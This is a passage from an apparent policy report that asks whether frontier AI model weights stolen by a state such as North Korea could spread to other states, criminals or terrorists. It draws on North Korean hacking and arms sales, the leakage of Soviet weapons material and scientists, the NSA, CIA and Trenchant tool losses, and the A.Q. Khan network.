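North Korean hackers have also approached people who work in AI. In June 2026 TraderTraitor, the group behind the Bybit and Binance thefts, posed as recruiters for three fake companies. Its targets included people in AI, cybersecurity and blockchain, according to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026). The group may have wanted the targets' cryptocurrency, their employers' secrets or both.

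The closest known approach to a frontier developer came on 31 March 2026, when hackers put malicious code into Axios, a free component that many programs use. An automated process that OpenAI uses to produce software downloaded and ran the code. That process had access to a certificate that identifies Mac software as OpenAI's. *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes that the hackers probably did not get the certificate and reports no evidence that they reached the company's intellectual property. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google attributes the attack to a North Korean group. Because Axios has so many users, the hackers may not have been targeting OpenAI.

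### Ransomware and what the money buys

In 2017 North Korean hackers released WannaCry, ransomware that locked hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. It earned them only about $140,000. Later attacks were more selective. In July 2024 US prosecutors charged Rim Jong Hyok, an alleged member of a military intelligence hacking unit called Andariel, over ransomware attacks on American hospitals. The prosecutors said the hackers spent ransom money on servers for further break-ins, including espionage against defence contractors, NASA and US air bases.

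North Korean hackers have also worked with other countries' criminals, so North Korea would already know some if it wanted to sell them a model. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported in October 2024 that Andariel had broken into a network months before the Play ransomware gang attacked it through the same compromised account. Andariel may have joined the attack or just sold the gang its access. In March 2025, Microsoft reported that another North Korean group was using ransomware from Qilin, a Russian-speaking gang that rents out its tools.

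The largest sums go to the state. Recorded Future reports that a group of governments monitoring sanctions on North Korea counted $2.8 billion in stolen cryptocurrency between January 2024 and September 2025, and tied the proceeds to weapons and missile programmes. The government has other expenses, and outsiders can rarely trace stolen money to a particular missile, so the company overstates the link when it claims that every successful theft "ends up on a launch pad". Still, a regime that pays for nuclear weapons with stolen money has a strong reason to steal anything it can sell.

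### What it has sold, and to whom

North Korea has exported ballistic missiles since the 1980s. The evidence for its dealings with governments is much better than the evidence for its dealings with armed groups:

| Recipient | What North Korea supplied or offered | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Scud missiles from the late 1980s, then the longer-range Nodong | Strong: Iran based its own Shahab-3 missile on the Nodong |
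| Syria | Scud missiles, help with a reactor, and materials for chemical plants | Strong for the missiles and the reactor, good for the materials |
| Pakistan | Nodong missiles in the 1990s, alongside a trade in centrifuge technology | Strong |
| Yemen's government | 15 Scud missiles in 2002 | Certain: the Spanish navy found them on a ship |
| Russia | Shells, rockets and ballistic missiles since 2023 | Certain: Ukraine has recovered the remains |
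| Hezbollah | Rockets and help with tunnels before the 2006 war with Israel | Moderate: a US court accepted it, but North Korea offered no defence |
| Hamas | Rocket-propelled grenades | Strong that North Korea made them, weak that it sold them to Hamas |
| The Houthis | An offer of weapons, including missiles, around 2016 | Good for the offer, weak for any delivery |

The Syrian reactor is the most worrying of these cases. Its design resembled that of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, which makes plutonium for bombs. Israel bombed it in September 2007, before it started running. In April 2008, US intelligence officials said that North Korea had helped to build it. Syria denied that it was a reactor, but the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2011 that it very likely was. In 2018, UN experts reported that North Korea had also sent acid-resistant tiles, valves and thermometers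 to front companies for the agency behind Syria's chemical weapons. So North Korea has been willing to help another government develop weapons of mass destruction.

North Korea's trade with Russia is partly barter. North Korea has sent millions of shells, more than 100 ballistic missiles and thousands of soldiers, and Russia has provided oil, air defence equipment and technical help in return. North Korea might want similar goods and help in exchange for an AI model.

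North Korea's record with armed groups is less alarming. Hamas could have got its grenades from Iran or a smuggler, and the offer to the Houthis went through a Syrian arms dealer. No public evidence suggests that North Korea has given any armed group a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

North Korea's weapons sales are an imperfect guide to what it would do with a model. Missiles travel by ship and a navy can find them, but a model can be carried on a portable drive or sent over the internet. Missile customers also come back for parts and training, which gives the seller some influence over how they behave, whereas someone who buys a model doesn't need to stay on good terms with the seller.

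### Could it run the model?

North Korea has less reason to keep a model that it can't run. The South Korean security company Genians found that Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group, runs AI models offline on its own computers, according to CyberExperts. Genians found no evidence that the group had trained one. Kimsuky's tools are suited to running small open-weight models on ordinary machines, so the finding is good evidence that North Korea wants private AI but little evidence of whether it could run a frontier model.

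North Korea's known hardware is unimpressive. MEXC's *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto* cites a South Korean research institute's report that the country uses banned Nvidia gaming cards. The article calls the card the RTX 2700, probably a mistake for the RTX 2070, which has eight gigabytes of memory. Holding a three-terabyte model would take about 375 of these cards, and the model would run very badly on them.

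But North Korea could buy better machines and install them at home, or rent some abroad through a front company. A few AI servers could hold the model, and even at smugglers' prices they would probably cost a tiny fraction of what the hackers took from Binance. Renting would be easier, but the servers' owner might copy the weights, and the host country's intelligence service might find them. One running copy could serve a team of hackers, though probably not thousands of paying customers.

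### Using it

North Korea would most likely use a stolen model to steal more cryptocurrency. Recorded Future argues that the regime would benefit from a productivity gain of 20 to 30 per cent in its existing operations and does not need to win an AI race. A gain of that size on the $2 billion stolen in 2025 would add $400 million to $600 million a year. This estimate is rough because a year's total can depend on one or two thefts, but it is several times Banerjee's tentative price of $100 million or more for a stolen model.

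North Korea's hackers already get much of this help from ordinary AI products. According to IntelFusions, Microsoft found in October 2026 that three of their groups used AI throughout their work, although people still directed the operations. A stolen frontier model would give them better answers and free them from the developer's controls. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic banned two of four accounts opened by North Korean hackers before the hackers had typed a request, and they abandoned the other two.

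North Korea might also use the model in its suspected biological weapons programme. Its scientists have less access to foreign colleagues and equipment than Chinese or Russian scientists do, so a model could help them more. This use would increase the danger from the state itself without spreading the weights to terrorists.

### Selling access or copies

North Korea could both use a stolen model and sell it. Losing exclusive access would deter China from selling, but it matters less to North Korea, which is not trying to lead in AI. The first buyer could still resell the model for less, which would lower the price North Korea could charge. Rival criminals could also use the model to rob the same exchanges that North Korea robs.

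North Korea could avoid this by selling access to the model and keeping the weights. Banerjee's argument that a state thief could not compete with the developer on price applies to ordinary customers, who can buy from the developer instead. Criminals might pay much more for a frontier model that never refuses. North Korea has few computers, but it could serve a small number of these criminals at high prices.

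Such a service would be a more plausible route to terrorists than a deliberate sale. Someone could use an account meant for hacking to get answers about biological viruses, and a seller who takes anonymous payments would not know who was asking. North Korea could block those questions or close the account, but only if it monitored how customers used the service. But customers could not pass on the weights, so the service would spread the danger less than selling copies would.

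The main argument against selling copies is that the extra money may not justify the risks. A $100 million sale would have equalled 5 per cent of the value of the cryptocurrency North Korea stole in 2025, and less than 2 per cent of what it stole in the first ten months of 2026. The sale would also give the buyer evidence of the theft and a model that might help other hackers. But if exchanges improved their security and thefts fell, a single sale could be worth a large part of a year's income.

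Fear of retaliation would restrain North Korea less than it would most states. After the discovery of the Syrian reactor, Israel bombed Syria and left North Korea alone. The United States continued nuclear talks with North Korea and removed it from the list of state sponsors of terrorism in October 2008. North Korea now has more nuclear weapons and is already under heavy sanctions, so its leaders might expect to get away with selling a model to a criminal gang. They could not expect to get away with it if terrorists used the model to kill thousands of people, so a knowing sale to terrorists remains very unlikely.

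China could put more pressure on North Korea than anyone else. It accounts for more than 90 per cent of North Korea's recorded trade, and many of North Korea's hackers, remote workers and money launderers operate from Chinese territory. China would strongly oppose any sale that might arm terrorists. But Chinese pressure did not stop the missile trade, and China might not know about a sale. It might also prefer to obtain a copy of the weights for itself.

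### Trading it to another state

North Korea seems more likely to barter a stolen American model with Russia or Iran than to sell it to criminals. Both countries have something it wants, long experience of trading with it, and their own reasons to keep quiet about the model. Russia could offer military technology that North Korea can't easily buy with cryptocurrency. But Russia's hackers might be able to steal a model themselves, and Russia has few of the chips needed to use one widely. Iran may be keener to trade because its hackers are less capable than Russia's.

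A trade would leave the weights with two governments, each with its own contractors, officials and allies. If Iran were the buyer, it might share the model with the Houthis for missile work. North Korea would have no say in that and might not learn of it.

### Demanding a ransom

North Korea could also try to sell the weights back to the developer they came from. Its remote workers have already stolen employers' data and demanded money for it, and a frontier developer could pay more than most employers. The developer might pay to keep the weights off the internet, even though it could not verify that the thieves had deleted their copy.

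If it refused, the hackers would have to decide whether to carry out their threat. North Korea has published a company's secrets before. In 2014 its hackers broke into Sony Pictures, which was preparing to release a comedy about killing the North Korean leader, and put unreleased films and thousands of internal emails online. The United States responded mainly with sanctions and, years later, criminal charges. Publishing a model would destroy its sale value and invite a much stronger response, so the hackers might well be bluffing. But if they went ahead, terrorists could get the weights without dealing with North Korea.

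## Leakage through collapse, defection and rogue insiders of a state

A stolen model could also leak if the state that held it collapsed, a scientist defected, or a trusted employee took a copy. Since 1990 governments have lost bomb material, weapons scientists and hacking tools in these ways, and outsiders have traced many of them to their later users.

### What escaped when the Soviet Union collapsed

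The break-up of the Soviet Union in 1991 left thousands of weapons scientists with employers that could hardly pay them. *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge* (Weiner, 2011) describes the suicide in October 1996 of Vladimir Nechai, who ran one of Russia's leading nuclear weapons institutes. His staff had gone five months without pay, and their wages, when paid, averaged about $30 a month.

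Nuclear material soon went missing. Potter and Sokova (2002), in *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS*, list 18 cases from 1991 to 2001 that involved plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the materials that can fuel a bomb. Four of them involved more than a kilogram of uranium enriched to at least 80 per cent:

| Case | Amount | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Podolsk, Russia, 1992 | 1.5 kg | Police caught the thief at a railway station during an unrelated investigation |
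| St Petersburg, Russia, 1994 | 3.05 kg | Russia reported the arrest of three sellers, but no other source confirms it |
| Prague, 1994 | 2.7 kg | Police found it in a parked car after an anonymous tip |
| Sukhumi, Georgia, between 1992 and 1997 | About 2 kg | Inspectors found it missing from an abandoned institute and never traced it |

The four cases add up to about 9 kilograms. A bomb needs at least 25 kilograms of such uranium, according to Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley in the Arms Control Association's *An Unrealized Nexus?*. The known thieves therefore took a little over a third of that minimum, and police recovered most of it. In 1998, a group of workers in Russia's Chelyabinsk region tried to steal a larger amount, 18.5 kilograms of uranium of unknown quality, but Russian security officers stopped them before any of it left the site.

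The typical thief of the early 1990s was a poor employee who acted alone and had no buyer. Most of those who found a buyer were dealing with undercover police or intelligence officers. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found much the same in 183 incidents from 2001 to 2006. Sellers overestimated what their goods were worth and often offered material that was useless for a weapon. Crime groups took part in 12 incidents. Only three incidents had even a loose connection to terrorists, and nobody could confirm any of them.

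Police may have caught only the clumsy smugglers. Border equipment could not detect highly enriched uranium, and a Russian customs officer said in 2001 that he knew of more than 200 cases his colleagues had not reported. *Why Nuclear Smuggling Matters* (2008) warns that seizures may not represent the whole trade. It also says that Iran and al-Qaeda tried to exploit Russia's weak security, with uncertain results. Still, more than 30 years have passed without a terrorist nuclear explosion. A hidden trade may well have existed, but it probably did not supply terrorists with enough material for a working bomb.

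### Where the scientists went

The Soviet biological weapons complex employed about 70,000 people, according to Jonathan Tucker's *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999). Its best-known defectors took their knowledge to Western governments and revealed how large the programme was. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989. Kenneth Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian part of the complex, left for the United States in 1992. A defector from a state with a stolen model might likewise tell the developer about a theft it had never noticed.

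Other scientists had offers from less friendly governments. Iran offered some as much as $5,000 a month, when senior scientists in Russia earned about $100 and often went unpaid. Most refused, but Russian scientists told the New York Times that at least five colleagues had gone to Iran. The former director of one Biopreparat institute wrote in his memoirs that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow and heard nothing back. Investigators linked Iran's nuclear programme to Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had spent three decades at a Soviet weapons institute. The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) reports that he denied helping the programme or working on weapons.

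Some knowledge may have gone abroad without the scientists who held it. Tucker suspected that scientists were working for foreign programmes by email and fax, or selling copies of documents. Parrish and Robinson (2000) point to foreigners who came to learn, and note that Russia cited national security when it closed a course for Iranian students at a St Petersburg university in 1998.

Insiders can also steal for ordinary reasons. The same memoirs describe a Soviet scientist who stole a sample of dangerous, antibiotic-resistant tularaemia bacteria from a military laboratory in the 1980s because he needed it for his doctorate. He did so despite extremely tight security, and senior officials covered up the theft. An engineer with access to a stolen model might likewise take a copy home because it was useful for work, without intending to sell it.

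Nearly all the known or suspected customers for this expertise were governments. The nearest exception is Aum Shinrikyo, which recruited in Russia, but its biological weapons failed.

### Why so little reached terrorists

Western governments paid former weapons scientists to stay in their home countries. The United States spent more than $1.2 billion on such efforts up to 2008. The International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which several governments funded, paid them about $400 to $700 a month for peaceful research.

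The best evidence that the money helped is a survey reported in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005). Of more than 600 Russian scientists, about a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by Ball, gives the share as 12 per cent among those who had received a Western grant and 25 per cent among those who had not. The grants may not have caused the whole difference, because scientists with good Western contacts were probably both more likely to win a grant and less interested in moving to Iran. The survey was also about working for states, so it provides little evidence of whether the scientists would help terrorists.

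The programmes reached biologists late. By 1996, only 4 per cent of the Moscow centre's projects involved former biological weapons specialists. By 1999, about 1,000 biologists had grants, though Biopreparat alone had once employed some 9,000 scientists and engineers. Digges (2008) reports that auditors also found that a separate US programme often paid scientists too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. If money had been the main thing keeping biologists from emigrating, many more should have left before it arrived. Tucker thinks most did not want to leave their families and live in a foreign culture.

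The other common explanation is a shortage of buyers, which fits the smuggling cases well. Louise Shelley, a specialist in organised crime, disagrees. She argues in the Wilson Center's *The Links Between Organized Crime and Terrorism in Eurasian Nuclear Smuggling* that terrorist groups do provide a market and that criminals in the region are willing to work with them. Al-Qaeda's efforts support her first point, but a willing buyer also has to find an honest seller and be able to judge what is on offer.

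Even a successful purchase might have disappointed a terrorist group, because one unpaid technician could have brought it only part of what it needed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, concludes from past state programmes that information and expertise alone do not ensure success. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* supports this with the example of a former weapons plant in Kazakhstan, where the necessary skills came from years of shared experience.

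A lack of capable buyers and the scientists' own reluctance probably explain most of the outcome in biology. Western money may have mattered more for nuclear material, because it also paid for better locks, records and border checks. Neither explanation is very reassuring about model weights, because a state can't rely on its hackers to be reluctant to sell, and a seller of stolen software can find a buyer much more easily than a uranium seller could in 1994.

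Stolen weights do become less dangerous with time, though. A Russian official suggested that the owner of some uranium seized in 2000 might have stolen it in the mid-1990s and spent years looking for a buyer. Uranium stays usable for years, but a model that took as long to sell would probably be no better than free ones by then. For the same reason, a government's collapse would be dangerous mainly if it came soon after the theft.

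### The NSA's lost tools

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the NSA, the US electronic spying agency. The most damaging release came on 14 April 2017, according to CERT-EU (2019), the security team for the European Union's institutions. That release included EternalBlue, an exploit that could take over a Windows computer across a network without its user doing anything. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many computers still lacked it.

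North Korea's WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread on 12 May, 28 days after the release. On 27 June, Russian military intelligence used it with a second NSA exploit in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that looked like ransomware but destroyed data. NotPetya spread far beyond Ukraine and crippled companies including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. A White House estimate put the damage at about $10 billion. Ordinary criminals also adopted EternalBlue, but two governments carried out the best-known attacks with it.

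In 2019 Symantec's *Buckeye* revealed that Buckeye, a Chinese espionage group, had used some of the NSA tools at least a year before the April release. The first known attack hit a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016, according to ITPro's *Chinese hackers used 'stolen' NSA tools a year before they were leaked*. Buckeye's versions differed somewhat from the published ones and appeared newer, which suggests a separate source. CBS News reports that Symantec thinks the group may have copied the tools after seeing the NSA use them, but has no proof. Buckeye seemed to disband in mid-2017, but someone kept using its exploit with other malware until at least September 2018.

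Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got their copies of the NSA's hacking tools. CCDCOE's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)* says that hackers may have broken into a server the NSA used for attacks, or that an NSA employee may have left the tools on a remote computer by mistake. Suspicion also fell on insiders. Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, took secret material home for about two decades. In 2016 investigators seized some 50 terabytes of data from him, many times the size of a three-terabyte model. Not all of it was classified, and prosecutors never accused him of passing anything on. Nghia Pho, an NSA employee, took hacking tools home to work on them, and press reports say Russian spies got them from his computer.

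### Vault 7

The CIA lost its own hacking tools at about the same time. WikiLeaks began publishing documents about them in March 2017 under the name Vault 7. The source was Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer who had quarrelled with colleagues and managers. He copied the files in April 2016 and left the agency that November. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, partly for possessing images of child abuse.

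The path of the stolen files is unusually clear because a jury convicted Schulte and WikiLeaks published what he gave it. The CIA's own inquiry estimated that he took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, and found that the agency learned of the loss only from WikiLeaks, almost a year later. It also found that the CIA might still not have known about the theft if he had quietly given the files to a foreign government.

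Vault 7 did much less visible harm than the Shadow Brokers' releases, partly because WikiLeaks held back most of the working code. WikiLeaks did publish the code for one tool, Hive, and in January 2023 researchers at the Chinese company Qihoo 360 reported that unknown hackers were using a modified version.

### A manager and his portable drive

Peter Williams sold exploits made by his employer, Trenchant, for about three years, during which he rose to run the company. Trenchant, part of the American defence contractor L3Harris, sells hacking tools only to the US government and its allies. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that Williams used his access to copy the company's code from a network with no internet connection onto a portable hard drive. He then removed anything that identified him or the company and sent the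 code to Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg.

He signed his first contract in April 2022, under a false name, for about $240,000. A later contract was worth $2 million, a price the broker had publicly advertised. Together, the contracts promised him more than $4 million for eight components, and he received at least $1.3 million. The broker generally paid once it had confirmed that the code worked, and offered extra money for later support.

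Trenchant discovered the thefts only in October 2024, when it learned that a foreign broker had one of its components. It then had Williams supervise the employee who ran the internal inquiry. The company later suspended and fired another man, who says he was innocent. Williams signed his last contract in June 2025, days before an FBI interview that he knew was about the thefts. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the company's loss at $35 million.

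Williams's confession and the contracts establish the chain as far as the broker, Operation Zero, but what happened next is less clear. The US Treasury says Operation Zero resold stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", whom it has not named. Williams noticed that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold, which suggests a resale. The Treasury also imposed sanctions on a suspected member of Trickbot, a ransomware gang, for helping Operation Zero's owner. This links a suspected criminal to Operation Zero but does not show that the gang got the tools.

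This case is the closest known parallel to an insider selling a stolen model. The thief had authorised access and used a portable drive to take material off a disconnected network. Fear of prison did not deter him, even when investigators were near. Unlike the uranium thieves, he also had a buyer who published prices and could test the goods.

### Coruna's unknown origins

The iPhone exploit kit Coruna spread from a spyware company's customer to suspected Russian spies and then to criminals. It contains 23 exploits for iPhone software released between 2019 and 2023, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026). In summer 2025 the suspected spies hid it on Ukrainian websites and aimed it at selected iPhone users. By the end of the year the criminals had put it on many fake Chinese financial sites, where it infected any vulnerable iPhone and looked for cryptocurrency to steal.

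The kit may have begun with the US government or one of its contractors. Kaspersky (2026), a Russian security company, found that Coruna is an updated version of software used in Operation Triangulation, an iPhone spying campaign that Kaspersky uncovered in 2023. Russia blamed the campaign on the NSA. Help Net Security's *Coruna* (2026) reports that a founder of the security company iVerify also sees similarities to tools from groups linked to the US government. Similar code is weaker evidence of origin than a confession, because exploit writers change employers and reuse each other's work.

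Google has good evidence for the order in which it saw the three users, but they may not have sold the kit to one another. They could all have bought it from the same broker, or a later user could have copied it from a website that was using it. The dates are consistent with Williams being the source, but the court records do not show what his exploits attacked.

Coruna was also old by the time Google found it in February 2025. Apple had fixed the flaw behind the first captured attack in January 2024, so the attack worked only against people who had not updated their phones. The old exploit was still useful to thieves, and a stolen model slightly behind the frontier could likewise still help with a weapon.

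### The anthrax letters

An insider can also use a state's weapon without passing it to anyone. In September and October 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland. It used genetic mutations to trace the spores to a flask in his care, and found that he had worked unusually late in the laboratory shortly before the letters went out. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no jury weighed the evidence. The FBI had earlier spent years investigating a different scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government paid him $5.8 million in a settlement.

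In 2011 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the laboratory evidence and found it consistent with an origin in Ivins's flask, but thought the government had overstated its strength. Spores from the flask would have had to be grown again before they were mailed, and the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores in the letters came from. The reviewers did not judge whether Ivins was guilty. The material most likely came from an American defence programme, and Ivins is the leading suspect, but the case against him personally depends on circumstantial evidence.

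A state employee with permission to use a stolen model would be in a similar position and would not need to copy the weights. Few people would have such access. If 10,000 officials and contractors could use a safeguard-free model, Righetti's assumed rate for science graduates with AI would imply about one attempt at a virus weapon every 1,700 years. The anthrax letters suggest that the rate may be higher among people who work with weapons every day. But Ivins, if he was guilty, already had the bacteria and the training, whereas a hacker or a missile engineer with a model would have neither. A state could also log what its employees ask the model, which would catch some of those planning an attack.

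### Material, people and files

Weights have more in common with exploits than with uranium or scientists, although the resemblance is incomplete:

| | Enriched uranium | Scientists | Exploits | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the owner notice a theft? | Often, at the next inventory | Usually | Perhaps never | Perhaps never |
| How many users can one theft supply? | Very few | A few at a time | Any number | Any number with suitable computers |
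| What else does the user need? | A bomb design and engineers | Equipment and a team | Some hacking skill | Computers and, for a weapon, laboratory work |
| When does it lose its value? | Hardly ever | As skills fade | When targets install a patch | When open models catch up |
| Does use expose a copy to others? | No | No | Often | Not if it stays on the owner's computers |

Using an exploit usually means sending it to the victim's computer, where the victim may capture it. Buckeye may have got its NSA tools this way. But a state can use a model for years without sending the weights to anyone outside, so the thefts by Schulte and Williams are better guides than Buckeye or Coruna to how a state might lose a model.

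The NSA, the CIA and Trenchant each had at least one serious loss that became public between 2016 and 2026. Counting one loss for each gives a rough rate of three losses in 30 organisation-years, or 10 per cent a year. That is too high as an average because it leaves out similar organisations with no known loss. If there were ten comparable organisations in all, the rate would be 3 per cent, though undiscovered losses would raise it. A well-guarded model should be harder to take than a collection of small tools.

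These are the chances of losing a copy to anyone. The known users of the escaped tools were intelligence services, brokers and criminals, and none of the cases involved a terrorist group. That is somewhat reassuring about private sales, but less so about publication. EternalBlue was free to everyone from April 2017, so terrorists had the same access as North Korea and Russia. They probably ignored it because they don't use hacking to kill people. A published model that could help to make a virus would be just as easy to download, and much more useful to the few people who want to make one.

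## Private resale of state secrets: the A.Q. Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan stole designs from a European company for Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, then sold them to other countries while he ran part of that programme. Unlike Schulte and Williams, who stole tools their own employers had developed, Khan resold designs his government had obtained by theft. An AI model stolen by a government would leak in much the same way if the official in charge of it privately sold copies.

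### From translator to head of a laboratory

In the early 1970s Khan, a young metallurgist, got a job translating documents for Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium for power stations. The documents described a new centrifuge, a machine that spins uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the part that can sustain a chain reaction. These machines can make reactor fuel, or material for a bomb if they enrich the uranium further.

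India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. According to Wikipedia's *A. Q. Khan*, Khan had access to the most secret parts of the plant around that time, and Dutch investigators later found that he had passed classified material to Pakistani agents. The investigators could not establish whether Khan or the agents made the first approach. *Shopping for Bombs* (Corera, 2006) says that Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help and officials told him to go back and collect what he could.

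Khan returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975. He knew which company made each part of the centrifuge, and his buyers visited those companies with Urenco's drawings. In Corera's example, they would offer $1,500 for a part priced at $1,000, which encouraged the supplier to keep quiet.

*The Battle of the Khans* (Krepon, 2012) recounts that Khan found it hard to work under the head of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, or anyone else, and secured his own laboratory. By the mid-1980s Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. A Dutch court had convicted Khan in his absence, but he won his appeal in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), an American think tank, prosecutors then gave up because they could neither serve him a summons in Pakistan nor recover the documents.

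### The sales

Khan had surplus centrifuge parts to sell. Pakistan had replaced its P-1 centrifuge with a better model, the P-2, and he still had parts for the P-1. He also reportedly ordered twice as many components as Pakistan needed. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Western intelligence services apparently missed that he had started buying for resale because they thought he was still buying only for Pakistan.

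| Customer | Dates | What it received | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1987, then about 1993 to 1999 | Centrifuge designs and some parts, later about 500 P-1 machines | About $3 million for the first deal |
| Iraq | 1990 | Nothing, because it suspected a trap | None |
| North Korea | 1990s and early 2000s | Designs, a few sample centrifuges and lists of suppliers | Missile technology |
| Libya | 1997 to 2003 | 20 assembled P-1 machines, a warhead design and part of an order for 10,000 P-2 machines | Reportedly about $100 million |

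The first deal with Iran took place in a Dubai hotel room. Khan was not there, and Corera says he received less than a quarter of the money. European businessmen who had grown rich supplying Pakistan may have pushed for the sale as much as he did. Iran struggled to build its own machines from the drawings and came back about six years later for finished ones.

Libya wanted a complete enrichment plant with 10,000 centrifuges, each made of about 100 different components, or roughly a million parts in all. Albright and Hinderstein estimate in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that Libya could have assembled the plant in four or five years, and that it would have made enough uranium for about ten weapons a year. Khan's group also supplied Libya with a Chinese warhead design that Pakistan had obtained in the early 1980s. Handwritten notes on the design mocked the head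 of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, so they probably came from Khan's staff.

### Suppliers on four continents

Mark Fitzpatrick, who led the writing of a 2007 dossier on the network, told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that it had about 50 foreign members and 22 Pakistani ones. Its chief organiser, B.S.A. Tahir, was a Sri Lankan in Dubai who used a computer company as a front. A Malaysian company called SCOPE made about 15 per cent of the components for Libya. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors and power supplies, and a South African company built the equipment that feeds gas into the centrifuges. The Turkish workshops sent their products to Dubai with false papers, and Tahir's associates repackaged them there for Libya.

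Most participants saw only part of the business. SCOPE's owners seem not to have known what the parts were for, and many other suppliers didn't know either. The network preferred countries with capable factories and weak export controls.

### Slow detection and a slower response

The CIA learned of the 1987 Iran sale by 1989. Treverton and Arms, in *The father of Iran's nuclear programme*, say CIA analysts thought the sale was a one-off or had led nowhere. In the mid-1990s UN inspectors found Khan's offer to Iraq, but that discovery did not stop him either. The CIA and Britain's MI6 understood the Libyan deal reasonably well from about 2000.

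Governments often put other priorities ahead of stopping Khan. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance. The Reagan administration gave Pakistan a $3.2 billion aid package and a six-year waiver of nuclear sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association. After September 2001, the United States needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda. Khan was also a national hero, which made any Pakistani government reluctant to arrest him. President Musharraf removed him from his laboratory in March 2001, but the network kept supplying Libya because by then it made most of the parts elsewhere.

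The CIA eventually got inside the Malaysian factory. According to OODA Loop, American satellites followed a shipment from there to Dubai, where someone relabelled it "used machinery" and put it on a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*. Mishra (2006) describes how the authorities seized five containers of centrifuge parts from the ship in the Italian port of Taranto on 4 October 2003. They missed other parts on board from Turkey, and Libya later handed those over.

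Libya renounced its weapons programme that December. Khan confessed in February 2004, and was pardoned and placed under house arrest. The first known resale came about 12 years after the theft, and the seizure came about 16 years after that.

### The files that nobody could recall

From 2002, members of the network copied Urenco's old designs onto CDs in Dubai. Two years later, Swiss investigators seized more than 1,000 megabytes of encrypted files from Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, and his sons Marco and Urs. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) reports that the files included designs for smaller and more advanced warheads than Libya's. The CIA had recruited the Tinners, most likely in 2003, and apparently paid them well, but they do not seem to have told the agency about these designs.

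Swiss authorities destroyed the files under the supervision of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors. One senior IAEA official doubted that the Tinners were the only people with copies. Investigators could not establish whether the network had sold the designs. US intelligence officials told The Washington Times (2010) that agents from several countries, including Iran, North Korea and Syria, had approached former members of the network. Others in US intelligence disputed that governments had approached them.

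The digital warhead designs are the part of the case most like stolen weights. The CIA could track centrifuge parts by sea, which made it possible to stop the *BBC China*, the ship carrying them, but investigators found the warhead designs only by decrypting a suspect's computer. If Khan had sold only files, there would have been no shipment to intercept.

### Leakage or policy?

If Pakistan's leaders ordered the sales, the case is evidence that governments will sell dangerous secrets. If Khan acted alone, it is evidence that a government can lose control of secrets it meant to keep.

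Khan said in his confession he had acted without the government. Many experts doubted this, partly because it was convenient for Pakistan. Successive governments had denied reports of his dealings and obstructed investigations, and by early 2005 Pakistan had prosecuted none of the people it had detained. It also refused to let outsiders question Khan in person. Fitzpatrick told Dawn that a former army chief, General Aslam Beg, had encouraged sales to other countries.

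There is also good evidence that the dealing was private. Fitzpatrick found nothing to suggest that Pakistan sold the technology to raise money, and his dossier describes the sales to Libya as almost entirely private. According to Albright, Pakistani officials were genuinely shocked to learn about the advanced warhead designs on the Tinners' computers. Khan's pardon is weak evidence either way. It might have protected guilty officials, but Musharraf was also dealing with a popular hero who had reportedly smuggled out evidence about other people as insurance.

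Pakistan's government was most likely more involved in some of Khan's deals than in others. The Libyan deal looks unauthorized, the North Korean deal looks close to state policy, and the Iranian sales are somewhere in between. North Korea supplied missile technology that Pakistan wanted, and Corera thinks officials had a pretty good idea what Khan was giving in return. Corera suggests that they may have told Khan to do whatever it took to get a missile, without ordering him to trade nuclear secrets for it. A government could make the same mistake with a stolen model by giving a trusted manager a goal, a budget and no supervision.

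### The scientists who met Osama bin Laden

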